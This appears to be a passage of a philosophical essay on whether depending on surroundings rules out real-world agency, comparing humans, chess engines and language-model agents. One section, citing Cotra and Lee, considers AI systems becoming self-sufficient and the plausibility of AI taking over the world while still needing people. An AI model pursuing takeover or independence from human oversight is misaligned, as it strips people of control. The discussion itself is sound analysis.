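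People also arrange their surroundings to make a task easier. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh studied this in *The Intelligent Use of Space* (1995), partly by watching people cook, pack and assemble things. He found that a good arrangement can reduce the number of choices, make something easier to see, or replace a calculation. Someone who takes a machine apart and lays the pieces in a row in the order they came off barely has to remember how to put it back together. One cook, who had to spread several sliced vegetables evenly over a large platter, first set out each vegetable in its own row. People judge length better than area or volume, so she could tell from the rows how much of each she had left.

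In 1994, Kirsh and Paul Maglio measured a similar effect in Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button. Imagining the turn takes about a second. Good players often turn a shape just to see how it would look. A player without the button could still work out where the shape fits, but too slowly for the game.

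Kirsh's kitchen observations show that people arrange their surroundings to help themselves, as well as benefiting from what others have made. The cook set out her rows minutes before she used them, although other people made the knife, the platter and the kitchen. The observations do not measure how much worse she would have done without the rows. Whether such an arrangement counts as part of her mind is a separate dispute.

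### What children get from other people

Children need years of help before they can do most of this, and they may benefit from it partly because they are unusually good at learning from people. To test this idea, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The physical tasks involved following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or pointing, and judging what someone was trying to do.

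| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have an early lead in the social skills that let them learn what other people know, but not in every kind of thinking. On their account, this knowledge then helps children in everything else.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the experimenters were all human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species while the children read those of their own, often with a parent nearby. This probably exaggerates the gap on the social tasks. It does not explain why chimpanzees did as well as children on the physical tasks, since an unfamiliar experimenter should have lowered their scores there too. But the children were toddlers, and older children do far better than apes at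 many physical problems. This comparison cannot show how much of that improvement comes from teaching and how much from brain growth.

François Chollet argues in a 2017 essay that human intelligence depends on human culture as well as on the brain. His evidence is children who grow up without human company. He concedes that the evidence is scarce, but says that children raised in the wild "become effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language when they return. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the passage, which is part of his case against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which an AI repeatedly improves itself.

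The records of wild children are too poor to show exactly how much human competence depends on surroundings that people have made. Most of the stories are old and second-hand, and nobody examined the children before they were lost. Some families may have abandoned a child because she already had a disability. A better-documented case is Genie, a girl in Los Angeles whose father kept her in near-total isolation until 1970, when she was 13. She later learned many words but little grammar. But she had also suffered beatings and malnutrition, and researchers never settled whether she had been disabled from birth.

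Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in Romania. Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) studied 136 young children in institutions where staff gave them little individual attention, and moved half of them, chosen by lot, to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to remain in institutions. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged about 109. The random assignment makes it very likely that family care caused the 8-point difference between the first two groups. The larger gap to the third group is harder to interpret because that group was not randomly assigned. The trial also cannot show what total isolation does, because the children in institutions had some human company.

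In MIRI's reply, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't dispute Chollet's facts, only the inference he draws from them. The part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, but that doesn't mean the brain starts out blank and gets the design of its visual system from light. Nearly every child in our evolutionary past grew up with light, so genes that depended on light to complete the wiring could still spread. Yudkowsky thinks that if a tenth of children had grown up in darkness, the visual system would probably have evolved to develop without light. Nearly every child also grew up among people, so a child's need for human company doesn't show how much of the child's intelligence comes from that company.

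This reply succeeds against the argument from wild children, because a missing input can ruin development even if it carries little information, just as a missing key keeps a car from starting. But it does not affect the evidence from the explorers. Franklin's men had normal childhoods and fully developed minds, and they still did not know how to hunt a seal through the ice. Skills like seal hunting and nardoo grinding vary from place to place, and children learn whichever ones the people around them practise, so the content of these skills clearly comes from outside. How much of general reasoning also comes from outside remains open.

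Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who builds computer models of child development, argues that another reason human children need so much flexibility is that earlier generations keep changing the surroundings children have to cope with. A child has to learn rules and tools that her grandparents never encountered. In Eppe and Oudeyer (2021), *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, he compares children with ants, which also live in complex societies but have no cultural evolution.

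### Did people reason out their solutions or inherit them?

Where locals live well and newcomers starve, the locals must have acquired knowledge that the newcomers lack. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, emphasises reasoning as the source of such knowledge. Most food is part of a plant or animal that has evolved defences, such as poison, speed or armour. Humans get past these defences by working out cause and effect and by cooperating. They can invent a trap in an afternoon, while the prey would need many generations to evolve a response. Pinker writes that such stratagems "are devised on the fly" to suit local conditions.

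His example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Armadillos live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. At the entrance they light a piece of old termite nest, which gives heavy smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which they block with earth. They then listen at the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after they had dug several holes in vain, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear the knot and mark the spot. They found the armadillo on the next attempt.

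Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept that humans are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but think that this explains too little. Their "cultural niche" is a way of life in which people inherit tools and habits that no one could invent alone. Bows, for example, can differ in length, width, thickness, taper and curve. Small random changes to a fairly good bow will improve it about half the time, but someone starting from nothing faces a vast number of bad designs. The Inuit, who had only driftwood, horn and antler to work with, ended up with short bows that curved backwards and had a web of sinew lashed to the back, where the stress would otherwise break them.

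Pinker also gives learning from others a large role, because it spreads useful discoveries cheaply. Boyd and colleagues reply that cheapness alone does not help a population adapt. Suppose local knowledge is worth $b$ and working it out costs $c$, so someone who learns alone gets $b - c$. An imitator pays nothing, but benefits only if what she copies still suits current conditions, which happens with probability $q$. While imitators are rare, they mostly copy people who have checked the world for themselves, so $q$ is high and imitators do better than learners. As they spread, they copy each other, their information goes out of date and $q$ falls. They stop spreading when

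$$bq = b - c.$$

With $b = 10$ and $c = 3$, this happens at $q = 0.7$, and everyone gets 7, the same as before anyone imitated. For culture to make the population better off, it must also improve what there is to copy. Boyd and colleagues think it does this when people copy mainly where their own evidence is poor, build on earlier improvements, and choose successful people to copy.

The two accounts also differ on how much people understand their own tools and customs. If people reason out their solutions, some should know why they work. Boyd and colleagues cite food taboos in Fiji, which keep pregnant women from eating several kinds of seafood that can contain toxins. The women follow the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them. In experiments with a puzzle box, children copy even steps that look unnecessary, while chimpanzees mostly skip them.

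Blind copying is sometimes safer than experimenting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but small amounts of cyanide have no taste and do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who drops a step to save time will notice no harm that day. Wills had a similar problem with nardoo, which satisfied his hunger while his body failed.

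People depend on both inherited know-how and their own reasoning. Pinker says Yanomamö hunters inherited some of their know-how and improvised the rest. Boyd and colleagues describe Jens Reimer, a Greenland hunter who wanted to shoot from his kayak in 1824 but found that it veered off course when he put down his paddle. He fixed a plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. These worked, and others refined them over the next 50 years. Reimer reasoned about a problem, the younger men improved his solution by accident, and later hunters inherited it. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* similarly treats most learning as a mixture of trial and error and help from other people.

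The explorers' failure favours Boyd and colleagues' account of where a whole way of life comes from, and the knotted vine favours Pinker's account of where individual variations come from. The claim that no individual could invent such a way of life goes further than the evidence. The explorers failed while hungry, sick and short of time, and nobody has tested a healthy person with decades to try. The complexity of human artefacts doesn't establish the claim either. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich acknowledge in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently these artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning. They argue that culture stands out because it produces useful tools much faster.

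### Tools that disappeared

Groups that lost tools in their own homeland are a clearer test than explorers, who may fail because they are unfamiliar with a place. Boyd and colleagues consider the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland the best-documented case. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, most knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and none of the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams.

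The survivors remembered that these tools existed but could not recreate them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. They had known the country all their lives and had strong reasons to reinvent the kayak, but had not done so in about 40 years. This is stronger evidence than Franklin's disaster that competence depends on inherited knowledge, although it rests on one small population and a few visitors' reports.

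Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost difficult skills because a few thousand people were too few to maintain them. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, both of which their descendants gave up.

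In his model, each of $N$ people tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount $\alpha$, which is larger for harder skills. Luck and individual differences spread the results around that by an amount $\beta$, so a few people do better than their model. The average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N).$$

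A larger population is more likely to include someone who surpasses the person being copied, and the next generation can then copy her. Skill grows if the population size $N$ is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$ and otherwise declines. To use two invented ratios, a skill with $\alpha/\beta = 7$ needs about 620 people to maintain it, and one with $\alpha/\beta = 9$ needs about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would then keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

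Critics dispute both the Tasmanian history and Henrich's model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers make complicated tools where getting food is risky, so Tasmanians may have had simple tools because those were enough. They may have stopped fishing because other foods yielded more for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the data do not show that population size explains cultural complexity, and that people do not reliably copy the most skilled person, as the model requires. But Michelle Kline and Boyd (2010) found, in a small sample of ten societies in Oceania, that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Henrich and his colleagues have continued to defend the model.

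The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Colonists recorded the Tasmanians' tools while destroying the society that used them, so the record may be incomplete. The Tasmanians also lived on their island in isolation for 10,000 years, which shows they were competent even if they lacked some tools.

### What one person can do and what a group can do

There is fairly strong evidence that an individual who grew up among others can reason, plan and improvise almost anywhere, as the man with the vine did, but usually needs other people's knowledge to survive in a new place. She can learn it quickly. King joined a band within months, and Amundsen learned enough from the Netsilik in two winters to live among their seals and dogs. So the ability to learn from others is one of the most useful things a stranded person has, if there is someone to learn from.

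Groups are more self-sufficient than individuals, but not completely. According to Clarke, no Aboriginal group's territory supplied everything the group needed to survive in the long run. Men from Cooper Creek walked about 500 kilometres to fetch red ochre, and shields came from hundreds of kilometres to the north. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) attributes humans' ability to build on earlier knowledge to such connections. Hunter-gatherers move often between camps and live with many people who are not their relatives, so a discovery in one camp can reach many others.

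In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky remarks that human civilisation taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens". In Nicaragua, for example, new schools from the late 1970s brought together deaf children who had no shared language and whose teachers did not sign. The children developed a sign language, and younger pupils gave it a richer grammar. No child could have done this alone, but the group did not need to inherit a language.

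## Does human dependence answer the objection?

Human dependence answers part of the objection. It shows that a machine could rely heavily on people and still be able to act in the world, but not that a chess engine can, because an engine fails at almost every task even with all the support it needs.

### The reply in premises

The human-dependence reply makes no claim about how machines work. It takes a rule that people apply to machines and applies it to humans:

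1. If relying on surroundings that others supply rules out real-world agency, then humans lack real-world agency, since they rely on such surroundings.
2. Humans have real-world agency.
3. Therefore, relying on such surroundings does not rule out real-world agency.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. The first premise is hard to deny after the case of the explorers who starved beside other people's food. A surgeon also depends on things she didn't make, including an operating theatre, sterile instruments, an anaesthetist and electricity. With them she can remove a burst appendix and change her plan if the patient starts to bleed, but without them she can do little. The second premise seems true too, because real-world agency means bringing about a chosen result while circumstances change, and the surgeon does this.

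A critic could still reject the second premise by saying that only whole societies act in the world. But then the surgeon doesn't act in the world either, and the objection no longer distinguishes machines from people.

The reply defeats any argument that needing help is disqualifying in itself. Deep Blue needed a person to move its pieces. A paralysed grandmaster who dictated her moves would too, but she could still play chess. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) similarly argues that testing AI models without the search engines and code-running programs that many now use is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write. By the same standard, researchers should let people use their usual tools when comparing them with machines.

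Human dependence on surroundings shows only that such dependence doesn't rule out agency. It doesn't show that an AI is an agent, since a street lamp depends on the power grid and isn't one. The reply also doesn't address the Mind Matters argument, which is about the difference between closed games and an open world and doesn't mention dependence.

### Failing with everything in place

A chess engine depends on its environment, so it stops playing if someone cuts the power. A grandmaster depends on hers too, and would play worse while treading water in the open sea. But even with the power restored, the fastest hardware and an attentive operator, the engine still can't play draughts. The grandmaster, back in a warm room, could learn the rules in ten minutes and play a passable game.

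Let $a(t, e)$ stand for how well a system does task $t$ in surroundings $e$. Environmental dependence means that the score falls when the task stays the same and the surroundings get worse:

$$a(t, e_{\text{good}}) > a(t, e_{\text{bad}})$$

Narrowness means that the score is close to zero for most tasks even in good surroundings:

$$a(t, e_{\text{good}}) \approx 0 \quad \text{for most } t$$

Humans satisfy the first condition for nearly everything they do. That has no bearing on whether chess engines satisfy the second, and they do.

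The surroundings $e$ can't include anything that does the task for the system. Suppose we try to improve the chess engine's surroundings by putting a draughts program next to it. The pair can then play both games, but the engine contributes nothing to the draughts, just as someone who hires an interpreter hasn't learned Japanese. It is often hard to say, though, where helping ends and doing the task begins.

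In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo says that the algorithm that mastered chess is "essentially useless for real-world tasks". He adds that Go needed more flexible learning, but that the resulting Go-playing systems are still nowhere near generalising to anything else.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* lists things that a chess program never does, however large its network or long its training. It doesn't look for more games to win, claim victory when the opponent makes an illegal move, or try to frustrate a human opponent. Some engines have had a "contempt" setting that makes them avoid draws against weaker players, but programmers put it there. The post concludes that "trying to win" describes the program well only when it is choosing among legal chess moves.

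A staff member of MIRI, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky works, replies that chess systems are safe for another reason: they have very few possible outputs. People could generate all of them in advance and check that none is harmful. This may well explain why the engine is safe, but it explains less about why it is narrow. A grandmaster on a chess website can send only the same moves as the engine, yet she could lose on purpose because someone had bribed her, or set a trap that only this opponent would fall for. She can use facts outside the game to choose her moves. Better surroundings would not give the engine this ability; it would need different training or programming.

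### Generality, or a good fit with the surroundings?

*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, extends the reply from chess engines to large language models (LLMs). "Spiky" describes a system that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. The post argues that when people call humans general and LLMs spiky, they are judging how well each fits existing infrastructure. For most of history humans were the only available workers, so societies divided work into jobs that suit humans. Companies now put LLMs into those jobs with the same tools. When this goes badly, the post warns against immediately concluding that the models lack some "core of generality". If AI agents come to outnumber people, the best way to divide work may change to suit the agents, and humans may then look spiky.

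A commenter objects that humans are *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because they can reproduce both themselves and the civilisation they rely on. Language models can't, so they depend on humans but not the reverse. The reply is that humans are "hilariously bad at wilderness survival" without knowledge and support from a society. The commenter grants that an individual raised in comfort is not very general, but points out that small groups live in the wilderness without civilisation.

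Both are partly right about the wilderness. Forager bands live without cities or power grids, but they have tools, teachers and knowledge built up over generations, as the Yandruwandha did at Cooper Creek. They are evidence that humans can manage without *modern* surroundings, but not that humans can manage without any built environment.

The objector then proposes a test that doesn't involve survival, which is to build a power plant that generates one gigawatt, roughly enough for a large city's homes. Humans can do this without language models, but the reverse isn't true. To keep the comparison fair, the objector lets the models have robots with roughly the abilities of human bodies. The objector argues that the models would still lack the thinking needed to build the plant, even if most of the economy were organised around them.

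The defender of the post concedes some difference in generality, but argues that people have spent millennia building tools and social structures that help humans succeed, and at the time had spent perhaps two years doing the same for language-model agents. The defender expects a team of these agents to fail at the power plant in fairly ordinary ways: they see poorly, make little use of new tools, don't build tools to automate repetitive work, and keep retrying things that don't work. The defender thinks better supporting software could substantially reduce all of these failures, although it would take many rounds of improvement.

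No single human could build the plant either, so the test compares a large group of people with a large group of agents. The result favours the people, but the two sides explain it differently. If the agents failed only because nobody had yet built suitable tools for them, they would be like a surgeon with no operating theatre. However, humans built their own tools over those millennia. If people also build the tools that let agents succeed, people deserve part of the credit for the power plant, but if the agents build them, the post's explanation looks much better. The complaint that agents don't create tools is therefore the most important item on the defender's list, though it describes the agents of 2025 and could go out of date quickly.

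In a similar exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter doubts that humans are particularly generally intelligent. The commenter argues that in a completely unfamiliar setting, without the tools we rely on, we would struggle far more than a species that already lives there. Another replies, "We're not perfectly competent, but we're still general," because the human brain can both hunt in packs and do physics, while most systems that people might build for one could not do the other.

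According to this answer, depending on one's surroundings is different from having narrow skills. A physicist needs a laboratory, and a hunter needs a spear and a teacher, but the same kind of brain can do either job. Few people do both well, though, so the example is stronger evidence about what human brains can learn than about what any one adult can already do.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, relies on the same fact. Humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design, though these have little to do with life on the African savannah. A commenter replies, much as Chollet did, that a brain can do none of this without years of training by adults. Byrnes thinks this training matters less than it seems to, because curious people with a library will teach themselves. Either way, their dispute is about what a brain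 needs in order to develop, whereas a chess engine can't take up farming even after it has finished its training and has everything it needs.

### Who made the surroundings?

People made their built environment, whereas chess engines made no part of theirs. This difference holds only for groups, since the surgeon didn't build the hospital and a newborn has built nothing.

Whether a group made its surroundings also matters less than it first appears. Making them is good evidence of ability, but a group can have the ability without having made them. Suppose a few thousand people move into an empty town that strangers built, complete with workshops and a library, and learn to run it. They can now do whatever its builders could do there. A group can also lose an ability. The ancestors of the Polar Inuit made kayaks, but after the epidemic their descendants could not.

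Critics sometimes also claim that a robot's achievements belong to its programmers because it only executes their algorithm. An older forum comment, *AIs haven't demonstrated that they can learn to do anything the hard way*, replies that this "proves too much", because it would rule out real creativity in humans, who are also more or less deterministic systems. The comment still accepts part of the claim. A robot may learn to control its motors, but it doesn't learn how to learn this. It doesn't study the mathematics of control or the engineering of cheap, robust motors, so people have to. The robot falls short here because it can't do this further work, which would be true even if nobody knew who built it.

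Another version of the claim concerns goals. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm gets both its computational environment and its target from outside. Individuals do make themselves in this sense. An office worker's cut finger heals, even though she could not rebuild any part of civilisation. The LessWrong objector uses "autopoietic" for something much larger, the ability to reproduce a civilisation, which no individual has. Present machines do differ from living systems in the way Jaeger describes, but that difference has little to do with the power to bring things about. A soldier can hold a bridge even though his officers set that goal for him.

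### Who can repair them?

Whether a system can repair the things it relies on is a better test than whether it made them, because repair concerns what the system can do now. A tester can remove or break one of those things and see whether the system can restore it.

Most individuals fail the repair test for most of what they rely on. Someone may be able to sew on a button or change a fuse, but not restart a power station. A forager band does better, because its members can make a new net or spear from what grows nearby. Large societies can repair far more things, but only while the right specialists are alive. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gives an example in a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and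 leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Billions of intelligent people would then fail the repair test for a while, much as the Polar Inuit did.

The same test applies to machines as a group. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, data centres and robots, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. She says they clearly can't do this today. In the debate with Lee, she guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it.

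Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%. Much of Lee's doubt concerns repair. A human body, with the right inputs, can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A simple calculation shows why durability matters so much. If a robot works for $L$ days before it wears out, and replacing it takes $W$ robot-days of labour, including the mining and the factory work, then each robot can produce

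$$r = \frac{L}{W}$$

replacements. The population shrinks whenever $r$ is below 1. With the invented values $L = 7$ and $W = 10$, a thousand robots could replace only 700 of themselves, and those could replace only 490. Starting with a million would merely delay the end. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. Better software could reduce $W$ by making the robots more productive, but Lee's concern about $L$ would remain.

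An AI system can also fail the repair test more because of its surroundings than its ability. Cotra notes that a system might be capable of running everything while people still built and maintained the power stations by hand. If the people then died, the power might fail before the system had enough robots in place, much as a skilled surgeon would struggle to operate in an empty field.

An agent can act in the world without being able to repair what it depends on. Kings have ruled without being able to grow their own food, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still needing people for key physical tasks. But such systems couldn't kill everyone without destroying themselves too. The LessWrong objector is right that language models depend on humans in a way that humans don't depend on them. That dependence gives humans some power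 over the models, but it doesn't determine how much the models can do while it lasts.

### Who can relearn when things change?

When surroundings change and nobody can change them back, a system has to acquire new skills. Unlike chess engines, humans can do this individually as well as in groups. John King learned to live with the Yandruwandha within months. An office worker whose company replaces all its software will make mistakes for a few weeks, then work normally again.

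*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", one that makes other capabilities easier to acquire, and cites the many habitats humans have come to occupy. Those habitats are better evidence about groups than about lone people, who usually need a teacher. Dependence can even help people relearn. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) counts human reliance on tools and language as a benefit because it is part of how people adapt to new environments. King could learn about nardoo from the women who gave it to him partly because humans are well equipped to rely on each other.

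A finished chess engine does not relearn. If knights start moving like bishops, someone has to rewrite the rules in its code, and the weights that people or training gave to knights will also be wrong. AlphaZero's training method could produce a strong player of the new game in hours, but only after people supplied the new rules and started the training. A grandmaster who heard about the change would play badly for a while but would follow the new rules from the start.

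Language-model agents are harder to classify. Each is a language model inside a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Such an agent can often follow unfamiliar instructions at once, which no chess engine can do. But Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind humans in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and she didn't think a better harness alone would fix this.

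The defender of *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* suggests that slow learning matters much less if developers can train a system once on a task and then copy it wherever they need it. People have to learn quickly from few examples because each new worker starts from scratch. Copying works well for tasks that recur in the same form, but it does little for a problem that occurs once, such as a flooded building site. For now, the developers who notice that a system needs retraining are also mostly people. When Cotra and Lee discuss restarting the chip factories, Cotra pictures machines that could learn the work for themselves by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and working it out by trial and error.

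### Four cases

The office worker in the table is alone on a forested coast, with her clothes and a phone that has no signal. The forager band is on its own land.

| | Many kinds of task in its usual surroundings | Made those surroundings | Can repair them | Relearns when they change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded office worker | Yes | No | Hardly at all | Yes, if she survives long enough; much faster with a teacher |
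| Forager band | Yes | Its tools and customs, over generations | Mostly, while enough skilled members are alive | Yes, though some changes are too fast or too severe |
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No; people reprogram or retrain it |
| Language-model agent | Yes, with odd gaps | Some software at most | Some software faults, but not the power supply or chips | Partly; it follows new instructions but is weak at learning on the job |

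The office worker is helpless by the standards of the forager band. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) makes a similar comparison between two toolmakers. Fred has spent years mastering the best tools of his time, while George makes far better tools with less effort because he works with a system designed for him. Fred would look incompetent on a modern intelligence test, as George would on a test based on the skills of Fred's world.

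The office worker is about as bad at making and repair as the chess engine. She was no better before she was stranded, since she couldn't have repaired the power grid then either. If either ability were necessary for real-world agency, she would have lacked such agency while she was booking flights, negotiating contracts and raising children. That isn't credible, so neither ability can be necessary for an individual. She differs from the engine in that she can do more kinds of task and can learn new ones. She keeps both advantages on the coast, though she may starve before they help her.

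A forager band has many members, so it is fairer to compare it with many copies of a chess engine than with one, and a thousand copies of Stockfish still can't cook a meal. A human group can do more than any one member could alone, partly because its members know different things, while copies of one engine all have the same knowledge. Copies of a language model could divide up a varied job and share their findings, though they would all start with the same weaknesses.

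The human-dependence reply therefore works much better for the language-model agent than for the engine. The agent can already do many kinds of task, so its need for a data centre and for people to maintain it is no reason to deny that it can act. Its trouble with learning on the job is a better reason for doubt, and the comparison with an office worker who is helpless on the coast does not remove that doubt.

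## Does ability belong to the agent or to the agent together with its surroundings?

In *Extended Intelligence*, David Barack of the University of Pennsylvania and Andrew Jaegle of DeepMind argue that intelligence belongs to an agent-in-context, meaning an agent together with the surroundings its ability relies on, such as tools, other people or the layout of a city. They argue that neither people nor machines are intelligent by themselves. They therefore think it is wrong to say that the office worker on the coast still has most of her abilities and just can't use them there, though that description seems natural.

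An agent's performance always depends partly on its surroundings. But how that performance varies across different surroundings depends heavily on the agent, and this variation is enough to distinguish a grandmaster from a chess engine.

### What a battery cannot do alone

Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a particular way when a particular thing happens. A fragile glass is disposed to break when something strikes it, even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. Similarly, a good tennis player could win many matches that she will never play. Dispositions come in degrees, so a cook whose pancakes taste awful still has a little of the disposition to make pancakes, while a rock has none.

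They prefer this definition to one that equates intelligence with a mechanism, because very different mechanisms, such as a brain and an artificial neural network, can perform a task equally well.

The argument relies on the claim that if a system is disposed to do R when C happens, then it would do R if C happened. This gives a test for the disposition, because a system that would not do R if C happened doesn't have it.

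The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to links of this kind. In it, a wire that can conduct electricity is fitted with a device, called a "fink", that disables the wire the moment someone connects it to a battery. The wire seems disposed to conduct, but it never would. Barack and Jaegle reply that ordinary wires don't behave like this, and that adding the device creates a different system with no disposition to conduct.

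Barack and Jaegle argue that an "autofink", a system that blocks its own disposition, is impossible. If part of a system always stopped it from doing R when C happened, the system would not do R when C happened, so it never had the disposition to. A fink must therefore lie outside the system whose disposition it blocks.

They use this result to decide which system has a given disposition. Suppose a battery, a wire and a socket together light any bulb someone screws in. Anyone who says that the battery alone is disposed to light bulbs has to explain why no bulb lights when the wire and socket are missing. The battery would have to be an autofink, so it can't have the disposition. Of all the combinations of these parts, including each part alone and each pair, only the full set of three passes the test.

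Barack and Jaegle argue that a fink need not do anything, so even a missing wire can block an ability. For example, coffee keeps a person awake, but not in a room without oxygen, even though an absence of oxygen can't act.

### Otto, Notto and Wotto

Barack and Jaegle then apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wants to walk from his Manhattan hotel to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. He takes wrong turns and doubles back, but the streets form a regular grid and the East River stops him from straying too far, so he eventually gets there. Notto makes the same trip with a notebook that helps him find his way, and he arrives much sooner. Wotto goes hiking in the woods, loses his phone and wants to get back to his car. The woods have no grid, so he wanders at random and can't find the car.

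If Wotto alone were disposed to navigate, he would find his way through the woods without his phone. He doesn't, so either he lacks that disposition or we have picked out the wrong system. Barack and Jaegle conclude that every agent, considered alone, is an autofink, because every agent needs some surroundings to perform its tasks. In Otto's case, the system that can navigate is Otto-in-Manhattan.

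The weak point is the choice of what to include in condition C. Barack and Jaegle first test Otto by asking whether he would navigate if he were in Manhattan, which makes Manhattan part of C, and he passes. Later they say that Otto without Manhattan is an autofink, which makes Manhattan part of the system. The same choice arises with the light bulb. They accept that a battery alone is disposed to send current through any wire attached to it. By the same reasoning, a battery alone is disposed to light a bulb when someone attaches a wire, a socket and a bulb.

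We can say "If Wotto were in Manhattan and set out for the museum, he would get there" or "If Wotto-in-Manhattan set out for the museum, it would get there." Both sentences describe the same facts, so the autofink test can't show whether the ability belongs to Wotto or to Wotto-in-Manhattan. The first has the advantage of describing Wotto even while he is lost in the woods. Unlike a rock from the same woods, he would do about as well as Otto if a ranger drove him to Manhattan.

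A glass packed in soft padding raises a similar problem. It doesn't break when struck, but we still call it fragile. Barack and Jaegle mention this example in a footnote and leave open whether it is a problem for their view. By the same reasoning, a surgeon in the open sea may still have her skill.

### Which surroundings count?

Even if the autofink test works, it includes too much. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Similarly, Otto's ability may rely on Manhattan without Manhattan being part of what has the ability. Barack and Jaegle call this the problem of external grounds and admit that it is "profound".

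Their answer is the specificity condition. For a given agent and type of task, a feature of the surroundings belongs to the agent-in-context if it is part of the smallest system that passes the autofink test and is not present across different types of task. Otto can't navigate without oxygen, but he can't play tennis or do mathematics without it either, so oxygen is not part of the agent-in-context. His notebook is, because it helps specifically with navigation. The agent itself is present in all its tasks, but they exempt it because the question is which surroundings to add to an agent already picked out.

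This gives a sensible answer for oxygen, but the notebook is a harder case. Otto reaches the museum without one, so the smallest system that gets there includes the street grid but no notebook. The notebook is included only if the task is to get there promptly. And if Notto also writes his recipes, appointments and tennis scores in it, the notebook is present across many types of task, as oxygen is, so the condition would exclude it. Language would be excluded for the same reason, although Barack and Jaegle list it as something that can belong to an agent's context. They expect some troublesome cases and don't claim that their two conditions settle every one.

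Another worry is that any change in the surroundings, however small, would create a new agent-in-context, so that nobody could compare Notto in the morning with Notto in the evening. Barack and Jaegle reply with an analogy to fitting a line to data:

$$y = mx + b$$

In the equation $y = mx + b$, the values of $m$ and $b$ determine the line, while $x$ varies along it. Likewise, changing some features of a context creates a new agent-in-context, while changing others doesn't. The paper doesn't specify which features are which. For a chess engine, the position on the board would presumably vary like $x$. If the rule for moving knights changed, it is less clear whether we would have the same engine-in-context playing badly or a different one.

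### Fred and George

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is specific to a context and a task, and cannot be compared between agents. Their main example is two toolmakers, Fred and George. Fred makes stone axes in the Old Stone Age, and George pushes buttons on automatic machines in the year 3000.

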